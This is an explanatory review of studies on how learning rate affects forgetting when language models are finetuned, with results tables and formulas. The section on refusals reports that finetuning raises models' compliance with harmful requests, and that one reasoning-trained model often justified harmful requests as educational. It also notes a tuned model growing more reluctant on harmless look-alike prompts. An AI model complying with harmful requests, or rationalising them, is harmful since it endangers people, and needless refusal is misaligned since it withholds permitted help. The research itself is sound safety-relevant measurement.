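# Whether a low learning rate reduces forgetting when language models are finetuned, and what this says about model capacity

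## What supervised finetuning, learning rates and forgetting are

Supervised finetuning (SFT) is the further training of a pretrained language model on prompts paired with target answers. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or to teach a model a task it does badly, such as calculating medical risk scores. The model usually improves at the new task, but it often gets worse at things the finetuning data doesn't cover. For example, it may solve fewer mathematics problems or comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse. Forgetting is this loss of prior capabilities, the abilities the model had before finetuning. The base model is the model before finetuning, even if earlier training had already taught it to follow instructions.

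The learning rate is the number that scales each change to the model's parameters. Lowering it usually reduces forgetting, often with little loss of performance on the new task. Because changing the learning rate doesn't change the network's size, a lack of capacity cannot be the only cause of forgetting.

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a digit and then to add two, and found that it forgot the first task when it learned the second. They named this effect catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*.

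### The loss and the update

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. SFT raises the probability of the tokens in the target answer. For a prompt $x$ with target answer $y^*$, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

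Here $\theta$ is all the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the target token at position $t$, given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. A few hard tokens, meaning target tokens the model gives low probability, can therefore make up much of the loss.

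This formula doesn't measure whether the model can still do mathematics or still refuses requests it used to refuse, unless the finetuning data include such examples. Two parameter settings that fit the new answers equally well get the same score, even if one ruins everything else the model could do. The formula lacks what *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls a retention signal.

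Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The parameters then move the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

The new parameters are the old parameters minus the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient. If $\eta = 0$, the parameters don't change, so the model neither learns nor forgets. The rates in use are tiny. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats 1e-6 (one millionth) as small, but 5e-6 and 2e-5 as relatively large.

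Hardly anyone finetunes a language model with the plain rule, though. The usual optimiser is AdamW, a variant of the Adam method that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of recent gradients and another, $\hat v$, of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the AdamW update in one line:

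$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \eta \lambda \theta_t$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) moved this term outside the division in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ makes Adam's step size nearly independent of the overall scale of the gradients. If every gradient became ten times larger, steps under the plain rule would become ten times longer, but Adam's would stay the same because $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ would both grow tenfold. Kingma and Ba show that the step for each parameter is roughly $\eta$ at most, however steep the loss. Steps are shorter when successive gradients disagree, and with the default settings they can reach about three times $\eta$ in one extreme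 case, where a parameter receives a gradient after a long run of zeros. So, ignoring weight decay, a learning rate of 1e-5 roughly means that no parameter moves much more than 0.00001 in one step, or much more than 0.01 in a thousand steps. Because the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps caps the total movement, a comparison of learning rates means little without the number of steps in each run.

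The learning rate also tends to vary within a run. It commonly climbs from near zero during a warmup and often decays towards the end, so the published figure is only the peak. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, avoid this by holding the rate constant after 20 steps of warmup. They also turn off weight decay.

### How researchers measure forgetting

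The commonest method is to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, before and after finetuning. Joshi and colleagues define two differences in accuracy:

$$\Delta_L = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{base}}), \qquad \Delta_R = \text{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

$\Delta_L$ is the new-task gain. $\Delta_R$ is negative when the model has forgotten something, and its size is then the amount of forgetting.

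How much forgetting a study finds can depend heavily on how it tests the prior capabilities. Joshi and colleagues average over nine categories, including coding, mathematics and the refusal of harmful prompts. Lin and colleagues mostly average over three benchmarks, for instruction following, mathematics and coding. Rofin and colleagues use six multiple-choice tests and take the option the model rates most probable as its answer. In an average, a five-point gain in factual accuracy can cancel out a five-point loss in coding. A multiple-choice test of this kind only requires the model to rank the given options, whereas a coding test requires it to write a working program, so the same model could look intact on the first and damaged on the second.

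The alternative is to measure the loss on text like that of pretraining, or on any data outside the finetuning task. Rofin and colleagues use a formal definition in which catastrophic forgetting has occurred when the finetuned model's loss on such outside ("out-of-distribution") data is much higher than the base model's. Measuring the loss can detect changes too small to alter a single benchmark answer, but hardly anyone can say what a rise of 0.05 means in practice. To make the loss easier to interpret, Marek and colleagues convert it in one experiment into an equivalent amount of pretraining. A multiplier of 90% means that the finetuned model predicts the old text only as well as if it had seen 10% fewer tokens in pretraining.

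A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, can be computed without an answer key. The KL divergence from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ is the average of $\log p(x) - \log q(x)$ over text $x$ drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to what $p$ produces. With the base model as $p$ and the finetuned model as $q$, it measures how far finetuning has shifted the model's predictions on the kind of text the base model generates. Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a similar shift in the model's outputs on earlier data. This is slightly stricter than treating it as loss of ability, because it also counts shifts that improve the model's predictions.

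None of these measures shows that the knowledge is gone, because, as *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) points out, a fall in a behavioural score does not imply that finetuning has erased the underlying information from the model's internal representations. Researchers working on small networks faced the same problem decades ago. French describes the "savings" test they used, which measures how long a network takes to relearn the old material. Quick relearning suggests that some of it survived. This matters for capacity because, if the old information is still in the network, the new task did not need the space it takes up.

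### Capacity and optimisation

One explanation of forgetting is that the network is full. A network of a given size can store only a finite amount of information (its capacity, commonly put at a few bits per parameter), and pretraining uses up part of it, leaving the rest as spare capacity. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text may have almost none left, and Marek and colleagues argue that such a model can absorb new information only by overwriting old information. Rofin and colleagues put more weight on the other explanation, but they explain that at fixed capacity, the better a model fits its pretraining text, the more of that fit it must give up to fit the finetuning data.

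No finite network can hold everything, but it is much less clear that ordinary finetuning gets near the limit of a network's capacity. For example, one of the datasets that Lin and colleagues use has about 10,000 training examples, and the models they train on it have three or four billion parameters.

The other explanation, optimisation, relies on the fact that many different parameter settings fit the same task equally well. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) argued from this that a network with spare parameters probably has a solution to the new task close to its solution to the old one. French had earlier explained that catastrophic forgetting occurs when learning moves the network to a point in weight space that is useless for the old patterns. The SFT loss does not distinguish solutions that preserve old abilities from those that lose them, so the kind a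 run reaches depends on the path it takes through weight space, which the learning rate affects.

Rofin and colleagues describe this as implicit regularisation, a bias towards some solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from any term in the loss. The 2016 work used an explicit penalty to keep the important parameters near their old values. The claim that small steps alone will achieve part of this effect is in a way bolder. Proposed explanations involve sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves around the current parameters.

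Both explanations can be true of the same model, and a little notation shows how. Fix some level $\ell$ of loss on the new task. Let $F(\ell)$ be the lowest loss on old text that any setting of this network's parameters could achieve while keeping its new-task loss at or below $\ell$. For a run that ends at $\ell$, the rise in loss on old text splits in two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{base}}) = \big[F(\ell) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{base}})\big] + \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - F(\ell)\big]$$

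The first bracket is the part that capacity imposes, and no training method can get below it. It can be negative if the network has room to improve on both kinds of text. The second bracket, which is never negative, is the part that comes from ending up at a worse solution than the network allows.

Changing the learning rate does not change the first bracket. So if two runs on the same network reach the same $\ell$ and one forgets less, the difference between them is due entirely to optimisation. The forgetting that remains in the better run could be of either kind, because nobody can compute $F$ for a real language model, and the best known run gives only an upper bound on it. This is why the claim is only that capacity is not the *whole* cause.

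### Three ways of comparing learning rates

That argument requires two runs at the same $\ell$. Many experiments hold something else equal.

The simplest design gives every learning rate the same number of steps or epochs (complete passes through the data). Joshi and colleagues use two epochs for their main runs. Neither choice controls how much the model learns. A run at a very low rate may forget little because it has learned little, so the comparison is informative only if it reports the gain on the new task alongside the forgetting. Batch size also confounds comparisons at equal epochs, because it changes the number of steps. With 10,000 examples, two epochs make 1,250 steps at a batch size of 16 but only about 310 at 64, so a low rate with small batches can move the parameters as far as a higher rate with large ones.

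Another design is to finish each run, pick the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that does best on the new task, and test that checkpoint for forgetting. Lin and colleagues do this because it resembles practice, where people care first about the new task. But the runs may then differ in length, and the best checkpoint at one learning rate may still score lower on the new task than the best at another. The selection also ignores forgetting, so a checkpoint that gains half a point on the new task wins even if it has lost ten points elsewhere, and on a small test set half a point may be noise. Joshi and colleagues object to choosing by new-task score alone, and their main criterion is the sum $\Delta_L + \Delta_R$. This takes forgetting into account, but by convention it gives a point of old ability the same weight as a point of new ability.

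The equal-loss comparison comes closest to what the argument requires. Rofin and colleagues compare runs at matching values of the finetuning loss, and in several of their experiments Marek and colleagues train each model until it reaches a fixed target. The number of steps can then vary, and shorter steps mean roughly proportionally more of them, which takes more computation and usually more passes through the same examples. Those extra passes are a problem when runs are matched on training loss, which can fall because the model is memorising the answers rather than getting better at the task. Two runs with equal training loss may then perform differently on questions they have not seen. Rofin and colleagues chose training loss because they wanted to compare solutions that satisfy the training objective equally well. They accept that they therefore cannot recommend how to balance forgetting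 against performance on new test questions.

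## Learning-rate sweeps on released models

A learning-rate sweep finetunes the same model on the same data several times, changing only the learning rate. Researchers have mostly run such sweeps on models that anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In most sweeps, the lower rate preserved far more of the model's prior capabilities and only slightly reduced performance on the new task. In one sweep, on long mathematical reasoning, the lower rate did more damage.

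### Medical calculations and product searches

Lin and colleagues chose two tasks that released models do badly. In MedCalc, the model reads a short note about a patient and calculates a clinical figure, such as a stroke risk score. The dataset has about 10,100 training examples, whose answers include the reasoning, and 1,050 test questions. In ESCI, the model reads an online shopping query and a product, and decides whether the product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. About 69% of the training pairs are exact matches, so a model that always gave this answer would look quite accurate. Lin and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the four classes and would give such a model only 25%.

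Apart from the learning rate, the runs on these two tasks used the same settings, with the AdamW optimiser, a batch size of 16, 20 epochs and cosine learning-rate decay. Lin and colleagues measured each run's general score at the checkpoint that did best on the new task, averaging the results on IFEval (following precise instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They left out any test on which a model scored below 50%, so the average for Gemma3-4B covers only IFEval and GSM8K.

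These are the MedCalc results for ordinary SFT, in per cent:

| Model | MedCalc at 1e-6 | MedCalc at 5e-6 | General at 1e-6 | General at 5e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

With the higher rate, the models averaged 2.4 points higher on MedCalc and 31 points lower on the general score. MedCalc has 1,050 test questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Gemma3-4B's 0.8-point difference is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, and Qwen3-4B's 3 points could be partly luck, but Qwen2.5-3B's 5 points are probably real. The general scores differ by 24 to 41 points, which is far too much to be chance.

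Lin and colleagues plot the base models' scores without stating them, but another of their experiments gives a rough estimate. They averaged the weights of each base model with those of its finetuned version. When the finetuning used a learning rate of 1e-6, the averaged models scored only 19%, 14% and 26% on MedCalc. The base models probably did no better, in which case ordinary finetuning at 1e-6 raised the MedCalc score by 30 to 40 points. So the low-rate runs did not keep their general ability simply by failing to learn.

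The results for the averaged models also suggest that some forgetting remained at 1e-6. The averaged Gemma3-4B had a general score of 76.4%, nine points above the same model after ordinary finetuning at that rate. Averaging pulls a model back towards its starting point, so the most likely explanation is that the base model scored at least 76.4% and lost nine points or more in finetuning. For the two Qwen models the difference was under one point. Lin and colleagues accept that a low rate doesn't always remove forgetting, and that in some settings it leaves a gap on the new task that is "not entirely negligible". In this sweep, Qwen2.5-3B gained its last five points on MedCalc only with a large loss on other tasks.

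Lin and colleagues were surprised that the models learned so well at 1e-6, because experience with earlier neural networks suggested that high rates give better results on new tasks. The length of the runs may be part of the explanation. Twenty epochs of MedCalc come to about 12,600 steps, and at 1e-6 this gives the same cap on parameter movement as one epoch at 2e-5, about 0.013. (Decay lowers both figures.) Gemma3-4B reached its best MedCalc score at 1e-6 only around epoch 12, so someone who tried this rate for one or two epochs might well decide that it was too low to be useful.

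### When the target is only a label

Lin and colleagues also trained on two versions of ESCI, one with only the label as the target answer and one that included reasoning generated with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A learning rate of 1e-6 gave a clearly better trade-off than 5e-6 when the targets included reasoning, but the two rates did about equally well with labels alone.

The label-only runs took more steps, roughly 61,000 over 20 epochs against 43,000 for the runs with reasoning, because they had 49,000 training examples rather than about 34,000. The label-only runs therefore had a higher cap on parameter movement, yet they tolerated the higher learning rate, so the cap alone can't predict how much a model forgets. Lin and colleagues suggest that hard tokens explain the difference. A bare label contains few of them, and in one of the paper's theorems the largest safe step shrinks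 as the number of hard tokens grows.

Another possible explanation is that training on thousands of worked answers changes how a model writes at length, which affects its scores on tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval that depend on long answers. Training on labels should change this much less. A further result from Lin and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested models finetuned on MedCalc with five multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, and the damage at a learning rate of 5e-6 was less pronounced than on mathematics and programming. They suggest that multiple-choice performance suffers less because the questions require only a short answer.

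### A larger dataset and a different best rate

MedCalc and ESCI are small datasets, so Lin and colleagues also finetuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on MetaMathQA, which has 395,000 mathematics problems with worked answers. The model is strong at programming and weaker at mathematics. GSM8K now measured how well it learned mathematics, and MBPP, a programming test, measured how much of its programming ability it kept.

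A fairly low rate again gave the best trade-off, this time 5e-6 rather than 1e-6. A rate of 5e-7 held back learning of the new task. These runs lasted two epochs with batches of 128, or about 6,200 steps, half as many as on MedCalc. With fewer steps, each one has to change the model more. A developer therefore can't simply copy 1e-6 from the MedCalc experiments, because a rate that preserved general ability on one dataset could be too low to teach the model anything on another, or needlessly low if the targets are only labels.

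Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B on ESCI, where the base model already scored close to 50% with reasoning. They did not have the computing resources to test larger models or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

### Mathematics data and code data

How much a high rate damages a model also depends on what the training data contain. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, mainly ask whether a model that fails at an old task has really lost the knowledge it needs, but an appendix contains a small learning-rate sweep. They finetuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on either MetaMathQA or Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K, a set of about 110,000 programming exercises. Their general average covers five tests: MMLU (exam questions), BBH (difficult reasoning problems), TriviaQA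 (facts), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text). Scores are in per cent:

| Training data | Learning rate | New-task score | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | GSM8K 79.0, HumanEval 59.2 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics | 2e-5 | GSM8K 73.9 | 22.7 |
| Mathematics | 5e-6 | GSM8K 80.3 | 64.2 |
| Code | 2e-5 | HumanEval 60.4 | 68.7 |
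| Code | 5e-6 | HumanEval 62.2 | 71.5 |

On the mathematics data, training at a learning rate of 2e-5 lowered the general average by 46 points and even made the model worse at GSM8K, the kind of problem it was training on. At 5e-6, the model improved slightly at GSM8K and its general average fell by less than five points. The lower learning rate therefore reduced forgetting on this data without hurting performance on the new task.

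At 2e-5, some individual scores fell far below chance. BoolQ fell from 84.3% to 8.8%, although random guessing on its yes-or-no questions gives about 50%. HellaSwag fell from 74.2% to 12.2%, and guessing among its four options gives 25%. A model that had only lost the relevant knowledge should do about as well as guessing. These scores suggest that the model had mostly stopped answering in a form the scoring software could recognise, perhaps because it treated every question as a mathematics problem. So these 46 points do not measure how much knowledge the high rate destroyed.

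On the code data, the average fell by no more than a fraction of a point at 2e-5 and rose by 2.6 points at 5e-6. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the code data enhance general ability. That conclusion depends almost entirely on one test, because at 5e-6 BBH rose from 52.9% to 66.5% while the other four tests each moved by less than 1.5 points. There was some forgetting at 2e-5, where MMLU fell by 2.9 points and HellaSwag by 3.6, but a 5.8-point gain on BBH offset most of this in the average.

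Code may seem safer to train on than mathematics partly because the code run was shorter. Both runs lasted one epoch, but MetaMathQA is more than three times as large as the code dataset. With batches of 128, the mathematics run took about 3,100 steps and the code run about 860.

Zheng and colleagues also finetuned two other models on the mathematics data, but only at a learning rate of 5e-6. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept its general average, at about 72%. An 8-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 72.0% to 57.4%, losing 15 points on TriviaQA and 24 on BoolQ. The two models therefore forgot very different amounts at the same rate and on the same data, despite their similar size. A lower rate might have prevented the Mistral model's drop, but Zheng and colleagues didn't try one.

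### Refusals of harmful requests

Finetuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this damage comes from the training settings in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They then gave the models 520 harmful requests and measured the share of replies that were not refusals, which they call the attack success rate. To measure performance on the new task, they used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o grades the finetuned model's answers from 1 to 10.

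They gave the low-rate runs more epochs so that these runs would not learn less. Lowering the rate cut the attack success rate from 15.56% to 8.56% (from about 81 of the 520 requests to about 45). The MT-Bench score stayed the same or improved slightly, at about 3.9. At a high rate such as 5e-5, the number of epochs made little difference, because the damage occurred early and persisted.

Kim and colleagues give more prominence to a larger reduction, from 15.96% to 4.62%. That figure comes from their best combination of learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients of several batches before each update), so the reduction can't be attributed to the learning rate alone. However, the tuned model's score on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, so it may have become more reluctant to answer in general as well as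 better at refusing harmful requests.

Refusals are also hard to measure. Kim and colleagues mainly search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "illegal" or "I cannot", and count the reply as safe if they find one. A reply that begins with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions would count as safe. For the best combination of settings, they also had GPT-4o rate the replies for harmfulness on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5. This also showed an improvement, with the average score falling from 1.59 to 1.34.

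Noise is a more serious worry. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprisingly large variance in safety scores after seemingly inconsequential changes to the finetuning setup. A seven-point fall between two settings is weaker evidence if a trivial change can also move the score. But the evidence for a real effect of step size isn't limited to one pair of scores. Kim and colleagues consistently found that the further finetuning had moved a model's weights from their original values, the more harmful requests the model tended to answer. When they added random noise to the weights without any finetuning, refusals disappeared while the MT-Bench score declined only slowly. Refusals seem to be easier to lose than the general ability to answer questions, which would make them especially sensitive to large steps.

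The choice of data mattered at least as much as the learning rate, as it did for Zheng and colleagues. When Kim and colleagues replaced Dolly with 15,000 examples from another harmless dataset, ORCA, the model refused all 520 requests. The ORCA-trained model also scored higher on MT-Bench than the Dolly-trained one, so it had not kept its refusals by learning less.

### Long reasoning, where the lower rate did more damage

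In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more forgetting after one epoch at a lower learning rate, the opposite of what the other sweeps suggest. They finetuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems. The target answers came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and contained long chains of reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens. They kept only answers that reached the correct result. After one epoch, the model's instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of 5e-5, and to 40.5% at 1e-5.

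The model scored lower on all nine benchmarks, including instruction following, after one epoch at 1e-5 than after one epoch at 5e-5. Its programming score rose from 37.5% to 42.2% at 5e-5 but fell to 34.4% at 1e-5. The model also did worse on the new task at the lower rate, scoring 82.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 90.5% at the higher rate.

Ren and colleagues attribute this to stopping too early. In a longer run of eight epochs with a peak rate of 5e-5, most scores dipped sharply and then recovered. Instruction following fell from 64.2% to 35.6% at step 20, was back at 58.2% by step 80, and finished above the base model at 68.4%. On the same test, the average response grew from 3,700 tokens to 28,300 at step 20, close to the limit of 32,768, and ended at 3,800. The model seems to have learned to think at great length before it learned to reach a conclusion.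 Many of the failures at the low point may be responses that never reached an answer.

On this account, a run at 1e-5 passes through the same dip more slowly and is still near the bottom after one epoch. Ren and colleagues also published results after a second epoch at 1e-5, which can be used to test this. The table compares the short runs with checkpoints from the eight-epoch run, whose scores are averages over three random seeds. All scores are percentages, and the TruthfulQA column shows how helpful the model's answers were.

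| Run | MATH500 | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (instructions) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 94.4 |
| 5e-5, one epoch | 90.5 | 44.3 | 42.2 | 54.3 | 79.3 |
| 1e-5, one epoch | 82.2 | 28.7 | 34.4 | 40.5 | 61.6 |
| 1e-5, two epochs | 88.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 63.6 |
| Eight-epoch run, step 20 | 68.2 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
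| Eight-epoch run, step 40 | 88.1 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 77.9 |
| Eight-epoch run, step 80 | 90.6 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 81.4 |
| Eight-epoch run, step 640 | 95.3 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 96.0 |

The result after one epoch at 1e-5 fits the explanation well. On eight of the nine benchmarks, the score lies between the eight-epoch run's scores at steps 20 and 40, as expected of a slower run on the same path.

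After two epochs, the model is within a point of the eight-epoch run at step 40 on all five reasoning benchmarks, which include the two mathematics tests and the programming test. If it were only going through the same changes more slowly, it should also match on the other four benchmarks, but it is worse on all of them. Instruction following has barely recovered, from 40.5% to 41.6%, compared with 45.4% for the eight-epoch run, though that difference is not much larger than the variation between seeds. The difference on TruthfulQA is much clearer, at 63.6% against 77.9%.

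The low-rate run also had at least as much room to change its weights, as measured by the sum of the learning rates over its steps. That sum is about 0.0006 for the eight-epoch run at step 40, when it was still warming up. For two epochs at 1e-5, it is 0.0016 if the rate is constant and about half that with warmup and cosine decay. At equal skill in mathematics, the low-rate run had lost more of its other abilities. This is a single run, so it is not strong evidence that low rates are worse for such data, but early stopping doesn't explain everything. A longer run at 1e-5 would settle the question. It would need about 40 epochs to reach the same sum as the full eight-epoch run.

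The two low-rate runs differed greatly in length, which may explain why this result appears to contradict that of Lin and colleagues. Ren and colleagues trained for one epoch, which was 80 steps because they used batches of 256. At a rate of 1e-5, this caps parameter movement at about 0.0008. Lin and colleagues trained for 20 epochs at 1e-6, which gives a cap about 16 times higher even though the rate was ten times lower. Their models had finished learning the task when evaluated, whereas those of Ren and colleagues had only just begun.

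High rates did cause harm in the reasoning experiments when training ran long enough. Ren and colleagues trained for 16 epochs at a constant rate of 1e-4, and performance dropped broadly, including on mathematics. At a constant 5e-5, scores declined late in training on only some benchmarks, and with cosine decay from 5e-5, most benchmarks showed no late decline. In the constant-rate runs, scores on several benchmarks dipped, recovered and then declined again. Forgetting can therefore fall and rise again within one run, so which of two learning rates looks better can depend on when training stops.

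The recovery is also not clear evidence of retention. Qwen3-14B-Base had not been through instruction tuning, and the target answers came from a model that had. After finetuning, the model followed instructions better than before, so it must have learned some of this skill from the new data. A model can regain a score this way without having kept its original ability. The longer training did not improve refusals. Ren and colleagues report that the model complied with more harmful requests even as its reasoning improved, often after justifying the request in its reasoning as educational.

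### How much each run learned

None of these sweeps shows whether the runs it compares had learned the same amount. On MedCalc, Qwen2.5-3B scored five points higher at 5e-6 than at 1e-6 and lost 29 more points of general ability. Someone who thinks that forgetting comes from a lack of capacity could argue that the network was nearly full, so the medical knowledge behind the last five points had to displace something else. The sweep can't rule this out, because no run at 1e-6 reached the higher score.

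This reply is less convincing for Gemma3-4B on MedCalc and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mathematics data, because both models forgot far more at the higher rate without doing any better on the new task. But a test score doesn't measure everything a model has learned. If the higher rate led a model to memorise more of the worked answers word for word, that text would also take up capacity, and the two runs would still not have learned equal amounts.

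In the reasoning experiments, comparing runs at equal epochs had the opposite problem, making the lower learning rate look worse than it did at equal skill. After one epoch, the run at 1e-5 had learned less mathematics than the run at 5e-5 and had also lost more of its other abilities. Comparing runs at equal loss is necessary to separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of how much a model has learned.

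## Retests of studies that blamed supervised finetuning itself

SFT trains a model on answers that a person or another model wrote. Researchers call this off-policy training, as opposed to on-policy training, which uses the model's own outputs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 treat off-policy training as the main cause of forgetting. According to these studies, on-policy training changes a model only about as much as the new task requires, while SFT can move it towards answers it would hardly ever have written. If so, a lower learning rate reduces forgetting without removing its cause. But when Joshi and colleagues repeated several of the experiments with lower rates and smaller batches, most of the forgetting disappeared. On-policy training still had an advantage, though a smaller one.

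### The case for on-policy training

The best-known on-policy method is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with SFT on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, where the model must write the correct call to a piece of software. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on the new task and on six older benchmarks. As the new-task score rose, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

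Of the quantities tested, the KL divergence from the base model to the finetuned model, measured on the new task, best predicted forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across RL and SFT runs in a small image-classifying network, and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the small network.

A short calculation shows why on-policy training might keep this divergence small. Suppose that an answer is either right or wrong, and let $S$ be the set of right answers. If we sample from a model $\pi$ and keep only the right answers, their distribution is

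$$q(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(S)} \ \text{ for } y \in S, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = -\log \pi(S)$$

Here $\pi(S)$ is the probability that the model answers correctly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that $q$ has the smallest divergence from $\pi$ of all distributions that contain only right answers. $q$ removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. For a model that is right half the time, the divergence is 0.69. A dataset of someone else's answers can require a much larger change, because it may contain correct answers that the model would almost never give.

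But SFT forgot less than RL on the small network's task when Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal picked the correct labels closest to the base model's predictions. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any label of the right parity counted as correct. Their evidence suggests that training on off-policy data does harm only when it changes the model more than the task requires.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For SFT they used answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For RL they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their scores. SFT on MMLU questions raised the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no forgetting. Removing GRPO's penalty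 for moving away from the base model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler RL algorithm also caused little forgetting. Even SFT caused little forgetting if the model being trained generated new training answers at the start of each epoch.

One of their results is hard to explain by data the model didn't write. In a variant called Self-SFT, the model trained on correct answers it had written before training began. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after training on MMLU this way, compared with 28.9 points when it trained on the larger model's answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the data must be updated as the model changes. Yet by the calculation above, these answers come from the distribution closest to the base model among those that give only correct answers, so learning them should require very little change. The learning rate of 1e-4 seems a more likely cause of the loss.

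Chen and colleagues tried Self-SFT at a learning rate of 1e-5. The model forgot less than at 1e-4 but scored lower on the new task, even with more epochs. However, they trained for at most ten epochs at 1e-5, which limits parameter movement to half the maximum possible in two epochs at 1e-4, so the low-rate runs may have been too short.

### Self-distillation finetuning

RL needs a way to score answers, and often a developer has only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed self-distillation finetuning (SDFT) for this case. It relies on a language model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For each training prompt, SDFT works as follows:

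1. The model being trained (the student) sees only the prompt and writes its own answer.
2. Another copy of the model (the teacher) sees the prompt and the example answer, with an instruction to respond in its own way.
3. The teacher goes through the student's answer and, at each position, gives its probabilities for the next token.
4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
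5. The teacher's parameters move a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way (1% to 5%) towards the student's.

At position $t$ of the student's answer, let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the teacher gives to token $v$, and let $s_t(v)$ be the student's. The loss at that position is the KL divergence from the teacher to the student, summed over every token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{s_t(v)}$$

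SDFT adds up these losses over the whole answer.

The SFT loss trains the model to predict one token at each position of the example. The distillation loss compares the student's probabilities for all tokens with the teacher's, at each position of an answer the student wrote. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with the relevant example in its prompt. With the example, which is how it was used as the teacher, it also stayed close to the base model, at a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT.

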